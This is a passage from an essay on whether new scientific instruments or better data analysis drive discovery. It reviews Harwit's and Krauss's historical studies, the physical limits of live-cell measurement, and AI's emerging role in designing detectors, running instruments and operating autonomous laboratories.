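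Harwit also concluded that a new instrument soon stops revealing new phenomena. It remains useful for studying known ones, but finding more usually requires an improvement of several orders of magnitude. For example, telescopes that could separate points an arcsecond apart helped reveal quasars, but astronomers needed about a thousand times finer resolution to see that parts of some quasars seem to move apart faster than light. If cell biology works the same way, sequencing ever more cells would improve knowledge of familiar processes but seldom reveal new kinds. However, more data can sometimes act like a new instrument. Astronomy (2005) suggested that the volume of data from sky surveys might itself become a tool of discovery.

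One of Harwit's examples looks quite like Kepler's misfit. In 1961 an engineer at Bell Labs found that a radio antenna was about two degrees noisier than its known sources of noise could explain. Another system there showed a similar excess two years later. George Gamow and colleagues had already predicted that radiation left over from the early universe would fill space, so a well-read analyst might have made the connection. But it was Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson who, in 1965, knew their antenna's noise well enough to insist that the excess needed explaining. Even then, the explanation came from physicists at Princeton.

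One problem with using Harwit's list to compare instruments with analysis is that it counts kinds of object and radiation, though Harwit concedes that there is no unique definition of a phenomenon. Counting this way leaves out much of what analysis has achieved. Neptune adds nothing to the total because people have known of planets since antiquity, and general relativity doesn't count either.

Astronomers were also building new instruments quickly between 1954 and 1979. If most observing time went to instruments less than five years old, most discoveries would have come from them even if an instrument's age made no difference. A fairer test would compare discoveries per night on new and old instruments.

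When Harwit returned to the question 40 years later, he counted 60 phenomena and still estimated that there are about 100 to find, according to Moran (2022) in *Astronomy's upper bounds*. In 1981 Harwit had recommended looking into large detectors for gravitational waves, which astronomers have since built and used very successfully. That doesn't quite fit the view that new tools come before the ideas, because Einstein had predicted the waves in 1916 and physicists designed the detectors to find them.

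The broadest evidence comes from *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024), which covers 761 major discoveries, including all 533 that won science Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022. The other 228 came from popular lists of great scientists. A quarter of the discoveries since 1900 lacked an observation, an experiment or the test of a hypothesis. But every Nobel discovery used what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument, and he concludes that discovery isn't possible without such tools.

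The definition nearly guarantees this result because it includes mathematics and statistics. Roger Penrose's proof about black holes counts as tool-driven, although it needed no data. Statistical methods alone played a part in 62 percent of the discoveries. Krauss's finding is therefore evidence against the idea that clever people make discoveries by unaided thought, which few people believe, and it doesn't help much in deciding between new instruments and better analysis.

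*Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) is more useful because it looks at where tools come from. Of the 533 Nobel discoveries, 149 were methods or instruments. Krauss also studied ten tools that led to many later prizes, including the electron microscope, the particle accelerator and PCR. Their inventors had generally run into the limits of an existing tool. They were 34 on average, compared with 39 for other Nobel discoverers, and most hadn't been prominent.

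Most of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money. Ernest Lawrence's first accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, or $467 now. These figures are encouraging for people who want to fund many small attempts at new instruments, but they seem to cover mainly materials, not years of salary. A field may also need far more expensive instruments, such as a gravitational-wave detector, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

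Krauss argues that great tools come more from practical problems than from theory, but some of his examples don't fit this claim well. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, relies on an effect that Einstein derived in 1917. Max von Laue, who gets the credit for X-ray diffraction, was a theorist who reasoned that the gaps between atoms in a crystal were about the right size to scatter X-rays. Krauss's choice of ten tools was also partly a matter of judgement, because he included PCR as a recent example when the particle detector had a claim to the place.

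A list of successes can't show how often a new tool leads to a discovery. *Discovery tools* leaves out inventors who spent ten years on an instrument that led to no discoveries. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) has the same problem. It finds that about one in six major discoveries involved a reported stroke of luck, and argues that the real cause was usually the first use of a powerful new tool. X-rays, for example, were discovered in experiments with an electrical discharge tube. Predicting discoveries from new tools would also require knowing how many new tools produced no surprises.

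The Nobel committees add biases of their own. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) tried to sort prizewinning discoveries by whether the observation or the theory came first, but some fit neither description well. Sometimes a theory existed before the observations but didn't guide them. The classification also depended on whom the committee had rewarded. It classified the 1975 physics prize, awarded for work on the shape of atomic nuclei, as theory first, partly because the committee hadn't honoured the observations that prompted James Rainwater's theory.

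### Does AI draw scientists towards existing data?

If new measurements open up new subjects, it matters whether AI encourages scientists to make them. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI, and another program to represent each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less of this space than batches of other papers in the same field. AI papers also covered less of it in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

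In Hao and colleagues' analysis, the amount of available data seemed to be a major factor in how much a topic's researchers used AI, while the topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost nothing to do with it. Scientists who use AI also have little personal reason to move to other topics, since they publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations.

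The narrowing is small, and the title of the study overstates it. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so their narrower coverage doesn't mean that science as a whole is narrowing. Some of the effect may come from wording, because a program that compares texts will rate papers as more similar if they all mention neural networks. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of their evidence predates large language models. An AI agent that designs and runs its own experiments might behave quite differently from a scientist who applies a standard program to a standard dataset.

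Still, young researchers in cell biology have an incentive to analyze existing data. They can train a model on a hundred million RNA profiles this year, or spend several years on a sensor for enzyme activity that may never work. Hao and colleagues recommend AI systems that expand what scientists can sense and test as well as what they can calculate.

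## What new instruments can measure, and whether AI speeds up their invention

A new sensor can fail because the laws of physics rule it out, or because nobody has built it well enough. AI could help with the engineering but can't change the physics, so how much it can help depends on which of the two limits today's instruments.

### What stops today's instruments

Light is the best way to watch a living neutrophil, but it also harms the cell. A fluorescent protein can emit perhaps 100,000 photons before light destroys it. The light also produces reactive chemicals that damage whatever is nearby. Suppose a neutrophil contains 1,000 copies of a tagged protein and the microscope collects a tenth of their photons, or 10 million in all. A film that uses 10,000 photons per frame can last about 17 minutes at one frame a second, but less than two minutes at ten frames a second.

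Using fewer photons per frame would allow a longer recording, but each frame would be noisier. Photons arrive at random, so a brightness measured from N photons has a typical relative error of about 1/√N, which is 1 percent for 10,000 photons and 10 percent for 100. Engineers can make tougher dyes and more efficient lenses, but no microscope that uses ordinary light can reduce the error below that level for a given N.

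Overlapping colours are more of an engineering problem. Each fluorescent protein glows over a broad band of wavelengths, so a detector for one colour also picks up some of its neighbour's light. Suppose detector 1 receives 80 percent of dye A's photons and 20 percent of dye B's, and detector 2 receives the rest. The difference between the two detectors' counts is then

y₁ − y₂ = 0.6 × (A − B)

and software can divide by 0.6 to find how much more of A there is. With 100 photons from each dye, the random error in the answer is about 24 photons. If the colours are so close that the split is 55 to 45, the software has to divide by 0.1 instead, and the error rises to 141 photons, more than either dye emitted. So Plesa's limit of three or four tagged proteins isn't a law of nature. Dyes with narrower bands would raise it, and so would more photons, at the price of more damage to the cell.

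A cell's RNA can in principle be read without killing the cell. Sequencing needs enzymes and barcodes to touch the RNA, and bursting the cell is just the easiest way to bring them together. An experimenter could instead draw out a little of the cell's contents, but a small sample holds few copies of each RNA. If the sample contains a fifth of the cell's RNA and the sequencing method detects a fifth of that, a gene with ten RNA copies in the cell will go undetected about two-thirds of the time (0.96^10).

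Proteins are harder to count than RNA because no known enzyme copies them. Laboratories can turn RNA into DNA and then double the DNA repeatedly, and 30 doublings turn one molecule into about a billion. With proteins, an instrument has to detect the molecules already in the cell. Some proteins have tens of millions of copies in a human cell and others a few dozen. If a cell has 3 billion protein molecules and a machine identifies a million of them at random, it will entirely miss a protein with 1,000 copies about 72 percent of the time, while counting the most common proteins thousands of times each. A machine that read more molecules would miss fewer proteins, so this is mostly an engineering limit.

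Electrons can show much finer detail than light, but they can't get through a whole cell. The share of electrons that cross a frozen sample of thickness t without losing energy is about

e^(−t/λ)

where λ is roughly 300 nanometres in a powerful microscope. Half of them get through a slice 200 nanometres thick. For a neutrophil ten micrometres across, the share is about three in a quadrillion. The beam also delivers a lethal dose of radiation, so no amount of engineering will let an electron microscope film a neutrophil chasing a bacterium.

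### What the newer instruments can do

Several newer methods avoid one or more of these limits. The figures below come from reports published between 2022 and 2025, and throughput especially may have improved since.

| Method | What it records | Speed and throughput | Does the cell survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cell mass spectrometry (the Chip-Tip workflow) | Amounts of more than 5,000 proteins | Up to 120 cells a day | No |
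| Live-seq, which draws fluid from a cell through a tiny needle | RNA from about 4,000 genes | About 300 usable samples in the whole study | Yes, 85 to 89 percent of the time |
| Engineered RNA export, in which cells release their own RNA | RNA from a population of cells | Repeated samples over hours or days | Yes |
| Cryo-electron tomography, which images frozen slices in three dimensions | Shapes and positions of larger proteins | About 0.15 cubic micrometres every few minutes | No |
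| LICONN, which swells brain tissue and images it with light | Wiring, plus a few chosen proteins | About a million cubic micrometres in 6.5 hours | No |

Mass spectrometry can identify metabolites and modified proteins, which, as Aevermann and colleagues point out, sequencing cannot detect. But at 120 cells a day, one machine would need about 23 years to measure a million cells, an ordinary number for a large sequencing project. Methods that label several cells and run them together are faster but usually detect fewer proteins. The 5,000 proteins also came from HeLa cells, which are large, well-fed cancer cells, and a neutrophil contains much less protein.

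Machines that sequence single protein molecules are less advanced. A commercial machine from Quantum-Si fixes protein fragments to a chip and detects glowing molecules as they attach to the amino acid at the end of each fragment. How long they stay attached indicates which amino acid it is. An enzyme then cuts off that amino acid, exposing the next. Other groups pull proteins through tiny holes called nanopores and measure changes in an electric current. So far both approaches have mostly worked on purified proteins or simple mixtures, which are far easier to analyze than the contents of a cell.

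Live-seq comes closest to reading many genes in a cell that goes on living, and unlike Raman2RNA it sequences the RNA instead of predicting it. Wanze Chen, Bart Deplancke and colleagues used it to sample immune cells called macrophages and then watched how the same cells responded to a bacterial toxin. Only about half of their samples passed quality checks. A typical sample was also about a picolitre, roughly three times the volume of a whole neutrophil, so the method would need to work with far smaller samples before anyone could use it to study the neutrophil's chase.

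Felix Horns, Michael Elowitz and colleagues engineered cells to export RNA by giving them genes for proteins that package it and carry it outside in small particles. An experimenter can collect the surrounding fluid repeatedly without touching the cells. However, particles from different cells mix in the fluid. Barcodes can show which family of cells a particle came from but not which cell, so the result is still an average. Collecting enough RNA also takes hours, which is longer than a neutrophil's chase lasts.

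Cryo-electron tomography photographs a thin frozen slice from many angles and combines the pictures into a three-dimensional image. Covering a whole neutrophil would take about 2,000 of these images even if slicing wasted nothing, and in practice slicing destroys most of the cell. One of the largest public collections, from a single-celled alga, has about 1,800 images.

Most proteins are also too small and faint to recognise in the images. In Biohub's *Making the invisible visible* (2026), Scott Fraser, who leads imaging there, roughly estimates that electron microscopes can image 10 percent of human proteins in purified form and fewer than 1 percent inside cells. Biohub and the University of California, Berkeley, have built a laser phase plate, a device they hope will let the microscopes image more than half of the proteins that carry out cellular functions.

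The device works by changing the timing of the electron waves. Proteins hardly absorb electrons. They mostly delay the waves a little, and a detector misses this delay just as it misses the phase of X-rays. If the delay is a small angle φ, the wave leaving the sample is roughly 1 + iφ, where i stands for a shift of a quarter of a cycle. The detector records

|1 + iφ|² = 1 + φ²

so a delay of 0.1 radians changes the brightness by only 1 percent. Shifting the undisturbed part of the wave by a quarter of a cycle turns the 1 into i, and the detector then records

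|i + iφ|² = (1 + φ)²

which is a change of 21 percent for the same delay. Microscopists normally get some contrast by taking pictures slightly out of focus, but this weakens the coarse features that make a small protein easy to spot.

*Ultrabright laser brings details of proteins into focus* (Fattaruso, 2026) reports that scientists have known for nearly a century that shifting the phase of the electrons could radically improve electron microscopy, but only now have a reliable way to do it. Earlier devices put a thin film in the beam, but the films charged up and drifted. The new device bounces laser light between two mirrors until it is intense enough to shift the electrons' phase, so nothing solid sits in the beam. AI might have helped develop the mirrors, but producing the original idea instantly would have saved almost none of that century, because the delay was in finding a reliable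 way to carry it out.

LICONN, which Mojtaba Tavakoli, Johann Danzl and colleagues published in 2025, gets around a physical limit without breaking it. A light microscope can't separate two points closer than about

d = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is now the wavelength of light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light and a good lens, d is about 200 nanometres, too coarse to follow the thinnest branches of neurons. So the team embedded mouse brain tissue in a gel that swells about 16-fold in each direction. Points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which an ordinary microscope can separate. People supplied the idea, and AI traced the neurons in the resulting images. At the speed in the table, a single microscope would still need almost 400 years for a whole mouse brain.

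None of these methods is fast, broad and harmless to the cell at once. AI might help people develop one that is, and *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (*Nature*, 2026) proposes that helping to design instruments could be AI's most important contribution to science. The best evidence so far comes from physics.

### Detectors designed by computer

LIGO, an American observatory, detects gravitational waves by bouncing laser light along pairs of four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; final version 2025) looked for better arrangements of the mirrors, lasers and other parts. It counts more than 100 million possible layouts for ten optical elements, each with its own settings to tune.

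A computer can't easily improve a layout step by step, because a mirror is either there or not. Krenn and colleagues therefore started with a grid full of mirrors and beam splitters whose transparency could vary smoothly. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so changing its transparency can add or remove it. Their program, Urania, adjusted hundreds of such settings to reduce the noise that a simulator predicted, then deleted parts that made no difference.

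Urania used about 1.5 million hours of processor time to find more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a proposed upgrade to LIGO, even after the team had tuned Voyager's settings as well as it could. The best design for studying neutron stars just after they merge was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³), so it should detect about 69 times as many mergers.

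Nobody has built any of these designs. *Generative Optical Design*, a Caltech Experimental Gravity page by some of the designers, says so and suggests testing the key physics of one design with a small prototype at Caltech. Some of the beam splitters would need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1 percent. The search also left out several sources of noise, including the systems that keep the mirrors aligned.

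Two problems with Urania's designs are further reasons to wait for a prototype. When Krenn and colleagues tested designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania sometimes produced narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies, which would be useless in a real detector. Some simplified designs also had unacceptably high thermal noise, and the team had to redo them with longer light paths. The team caught both problems only because they knew what to look for.

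People also had to work out why the designs were good. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes one that puts an extra three-kilometre ring between the main instrument and the detector. After months of trying to understand it, the physicists concluded that the software was probably using a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried. Rana Adhikari, who had led the work on optimising LIGO, thinks the design would have made the observatory 10 or 15 percent more sensitive from the start. Finding it was an achievement even if the principle wasn't new, because thousands of people had thought about LIGO for decades and missed it.

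New instruments are getting easier to design. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) uses AI agents to improve gravitational-wave detector designs, with a simulator that shows which way to change each setting. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to handle choices that can't vary smoothly, such as materials. But both still optimize designs for a simulator, and a better design doesn't make a four-kilometre observatory quicker to build.

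Krenn and colleagues say their approach can work wherever there is a huge range of possible designs, a clear goal, and a reliable, fairly fast simulator. Microscopes meet these conditions because the physics of lenses and light is well known. The program XLuminA has rediscovered some standard microscope designs and proposed a new one in simulation. A sensor for enzyme activity in a neutrophil is much harder to design this way, because nobody can simulate how an unfamiliar molecule will behave among the thousands of others in a living cell.

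### Designs that worked when somebody built them

Tabletop experiments with light cost much less to try than observatories. As a student in Vienna, Mario Krenn couldn't find an arrangement of parts that would produce a certain quantum effect. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, he spent a few hours writing a program to search for one, left it running and found a proposed solution the next day. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a later search that found a new way to entangle photons, linking them so that they share a single quantum state. Krenn had expected each light source in the experiment to produce one pair of photons, but the program used them in a way people had not considered. Krenn's group then worked out the principle and published it in 2017.

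Another of the group's programs, PyTheus, found a simpler way to entangle two photons that have never interacted. Krenn first assumed the design was wrong, but in December 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's team in Nanjing reported building a working version. This is good evidence that software can supply the main idea for an experiment. However, the experiment creates a quantum state and doesn't measure anything new, and the team could build it from familiar kinds of optical parts.

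These programs are search algorithms, and each result is a single design that somebody has to interpret. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes a newer approach in which a language model writes code that generates a family of experiments. People can read the code, so they should be able to see the general rule and apply it elsewhere.

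Proteins are a better test for biology, since a protein can be a sensor. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington designed one for Ras, a protein that acts as a switch in many cells and is active at the front of some crawling cells. Active Ras binds to the sensor and pulls open a latch, which changes the colour of the sensor's glow. The sensor works in living cells, detecting the cell's own Ras and showing where it is active. A similar sensor for the enzyme that steers a neutrophil would reveal one of the hidden variables in the film of the neutrophil's chase.

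Software sped up the design of the protein, though much of it relied on physics-based modelling rather than learned models. The biologists chose Ras, supplied the piece that recognises it, and had to test versions in cells to check that the colour change came from Ras. Because the sensor uses two fluorescent colours and only three or four are available, a microscope could run one or perhaps two such sensors at a time, so a hundred new sensors wouldn't let anyone follow a hundred proteins in the same cell.

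Machine learning has helped improve existing sensors. Sarah Wait and colleagues trained three models on measured variants of GCaMP, a protein that glows when a cell's calcium rises. The models predicted how 1,423 untested variants would behave, and the team made the most promising ones. Some were faster and brighter than earlier fast versions. The predictions replaced much laboratory screening, but they depended on a large set of measured variants, which doesn't exist for a sensor with a new target.

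AI is also helping to design camera parts. An ordinary colour camera has a filter over each pixel that absorbs most of the light. Mabey (2026), in *AI-designed metasurface could make cameras far more light-efficient*, reports on a neural-network-assisted search for a surface with nanoscale features that sorts light by colour instead of absorbing it, which would send substantially more light to the sensor. Such a surface measures nothing new by itself, but it could be useful in biology because a microscope that wasted less light could film a living cell for longer.

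As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have built a biological instrument whose central idea came from AI. This is only weak evidence that AI can't supply one, because few people have tried. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says relatively little research has gone directly into automating the invention of experiments, and that an AI scientist would eventually have to design and commission instruments as well as use them.

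### Running instruments and reading their signals

AI has done more for existing instruments. LIGO's mirrors have to stay extremely still, so a control system measures their angle and pushes them back when they tilt. But between 10 and 30 cycles a second, the angle sensor picks up far more noise than real movement, and the controller shakes the mirrors in response. Pushing less would reduce the shaking but let slower disturbances, such as ground tremors, move the mirrors out of alignment.

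Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a neural network to find a better compromise. They measured how the mirrors responded, built a simulation from the results, and trained the network in it. They scored the network between 0 and 1 on each of several goals, such as keeping the mirrors aligned and keeping noise low in the 10-to-30 Hz band. They then multiplied the scores so that doing very well at one goal couldn't make up for failing at another.

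The network cut control noise in that band more than 30-fold on the real detector in Livingston, Louisiana. It ran for well over an hour in total across several tests in 2024. Overall sensitivity improved much less, because other noise remains. If control noise made up half of the total noise power, removing it would make the detector about 1.4 times (√2) as sensitive. Buchli and colleagues replaced only one of LIGO's many control loops, though they chose the hardest.

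Here AI clearly sped up the control step, on hardware that had taken decades to design and build. Conventional methods produced controllers that did about as well in simulation, but Buchli and colleagues judged them too unstable and aggressive to risk on the real observatory. Urania's designs ignore alignment noise, among other things, so making one of them work might require this kind of control.

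A Chinese company has gone further and let AI operate a scanning electron microscope. *电镜也能“自己干活”？* (上海科技, 2026) reports that the microscope took 304 usable pictures in 313 minutes, which the company's founder says is about as fast as a very skilled operator. It can load 38 samples at once and work through the night. But it uses well-tested conventional electron optics (张, 2026, *让电镜自己“上班”*), so it should produce more pictures of the kind people can already take. The founder also says its AI can't yet be relied on to find the right part of a sample every time.

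*Self-Driving Scanning Probe Microscopy* describes microscopes that scan a surface with a fine tip. A model predicts the result of a slow, detailed measurement at each point, and the microscope next measures where the estimated prediction error is largest. Choosing points this way can save time, and it is also a good way to find surprises, as long as the instrument can record them.

In imaging living cells, AI may help soonest with reading the signal. Martin Weigert, Eugene Myers and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of images of the same sample, one dim and one bright, and it learned to restore dim images made with as little as a sixtieth of the light. If light were the only limit on the 17-minute film of the neutrophil, using a sixtieth of the light per frame would extend it to nearly 17 hours.

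The network can't recover photons that never arrived. With a sixtieth of the light, the random error is almost eight times as large (√60), and the network compensates with what it learned from other images. That works well for common structures. It is riskier for rare ones, which may be what the biologist is looking for, because the network might smooth them away or replace them with more common ones.

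### Autonomous laboratories

An autonomous laboratory combines AI that chooses experiments with robots that carry them out. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) gives several examples. SAMPLE designs a protein, makes it, measures it and uses the result to choose the next design. Clio mixes and tests battery electrolytes. CAMEO maps how a material's structure changes with its composition while also searching for the best version, so it sometimes runs an experiment to improve the map rather than to find a better material.

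Such a laboratory could help most with inventing instruments by building and testing prototypes. A biologist who wants a sensor for a new enzyme may have to make hundreds of candidate proteins, put them into cells and check each one. Robots could do much of this. *AI-driven robotics for optics* applies the same approach to assembling optical instruments on the laboratory bench, a slow step that better designs do not speed up.

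*SPACESHIP* points out that autonomous laboratories usually search for the best conditions within boundaries that researchers set in advance, and rarely question those boundaries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly distinguishes between choosing well from a list of experiments and inventing one that isn't on the list. An autonomous laboratory equipped only with RNA sequencers might choose its experiments well and never discover that it needed to measure something else.

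Physics laboratories face similar problems. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) reports that researchers have used AI for each step of making quantum hardware, including design, fabrication, control and testing, but that no laboratory can yet do all of them autonomously. Ding expects that as AI produces hypotheses faster, checking them against the physical world will become the bottleneck.

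A dispute in chemistry shows why checking is hard. In 2023 the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials. They thought its software had misread the patterns, and that many of the supposedly new compounds were disordered versions of known ones. The robots had worked as intended, and the laboratory already had the right instrument. Readings from a new instrument would be even harder to check, because at first nobody would know what they should look like.

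### Results that would favour one side or the other

People can roughly test Amodei's claim that AI could raise the discovery rate of major biological tools tenfold from about one a year. If such discoveries happen at random and the rate is still one a year, the chance of five or more in a given year is only about 0.4 percent. But it often takes years to see that a tool is major, and people would have to agree on what counts before they saw the results.

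A single instrument could also provide strong evidence that AI can shorten the path to the instruments Plesa wants. For example, AI might propose a way to read 50 protein activities every second in a living neutrophil, somebody might build it within two or three years, and other laboratories might confirm its readings against sensors they already trusted. If AI instead kept producing excellent designs but the time from design to working instrument stayed the same, that would suggest ideas had never been the main constraint. The laser phase plate is already some evidence for this, but it is one case, and a long-delayed instrument gets attention partly because of the delay.

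A different experiment would test whether a new instrument was needed. Before the instrument's first data came out, AI developers could use existing records to predict what it would show, such as which side of each neutrophil has the active enzyme. If their predictions agreed with the measurements about as well as two repeats of the measurement agreed with each other, existing data had been enough for that quantity. If the predictions were no better than guessing, but an ordinary model given the new readings could predict the cells' next turns, Plesa would have been right about what was missing. The new readings might also fail to improve any prediction that matters to patients, as people who blame disease models and slow trials would expect.
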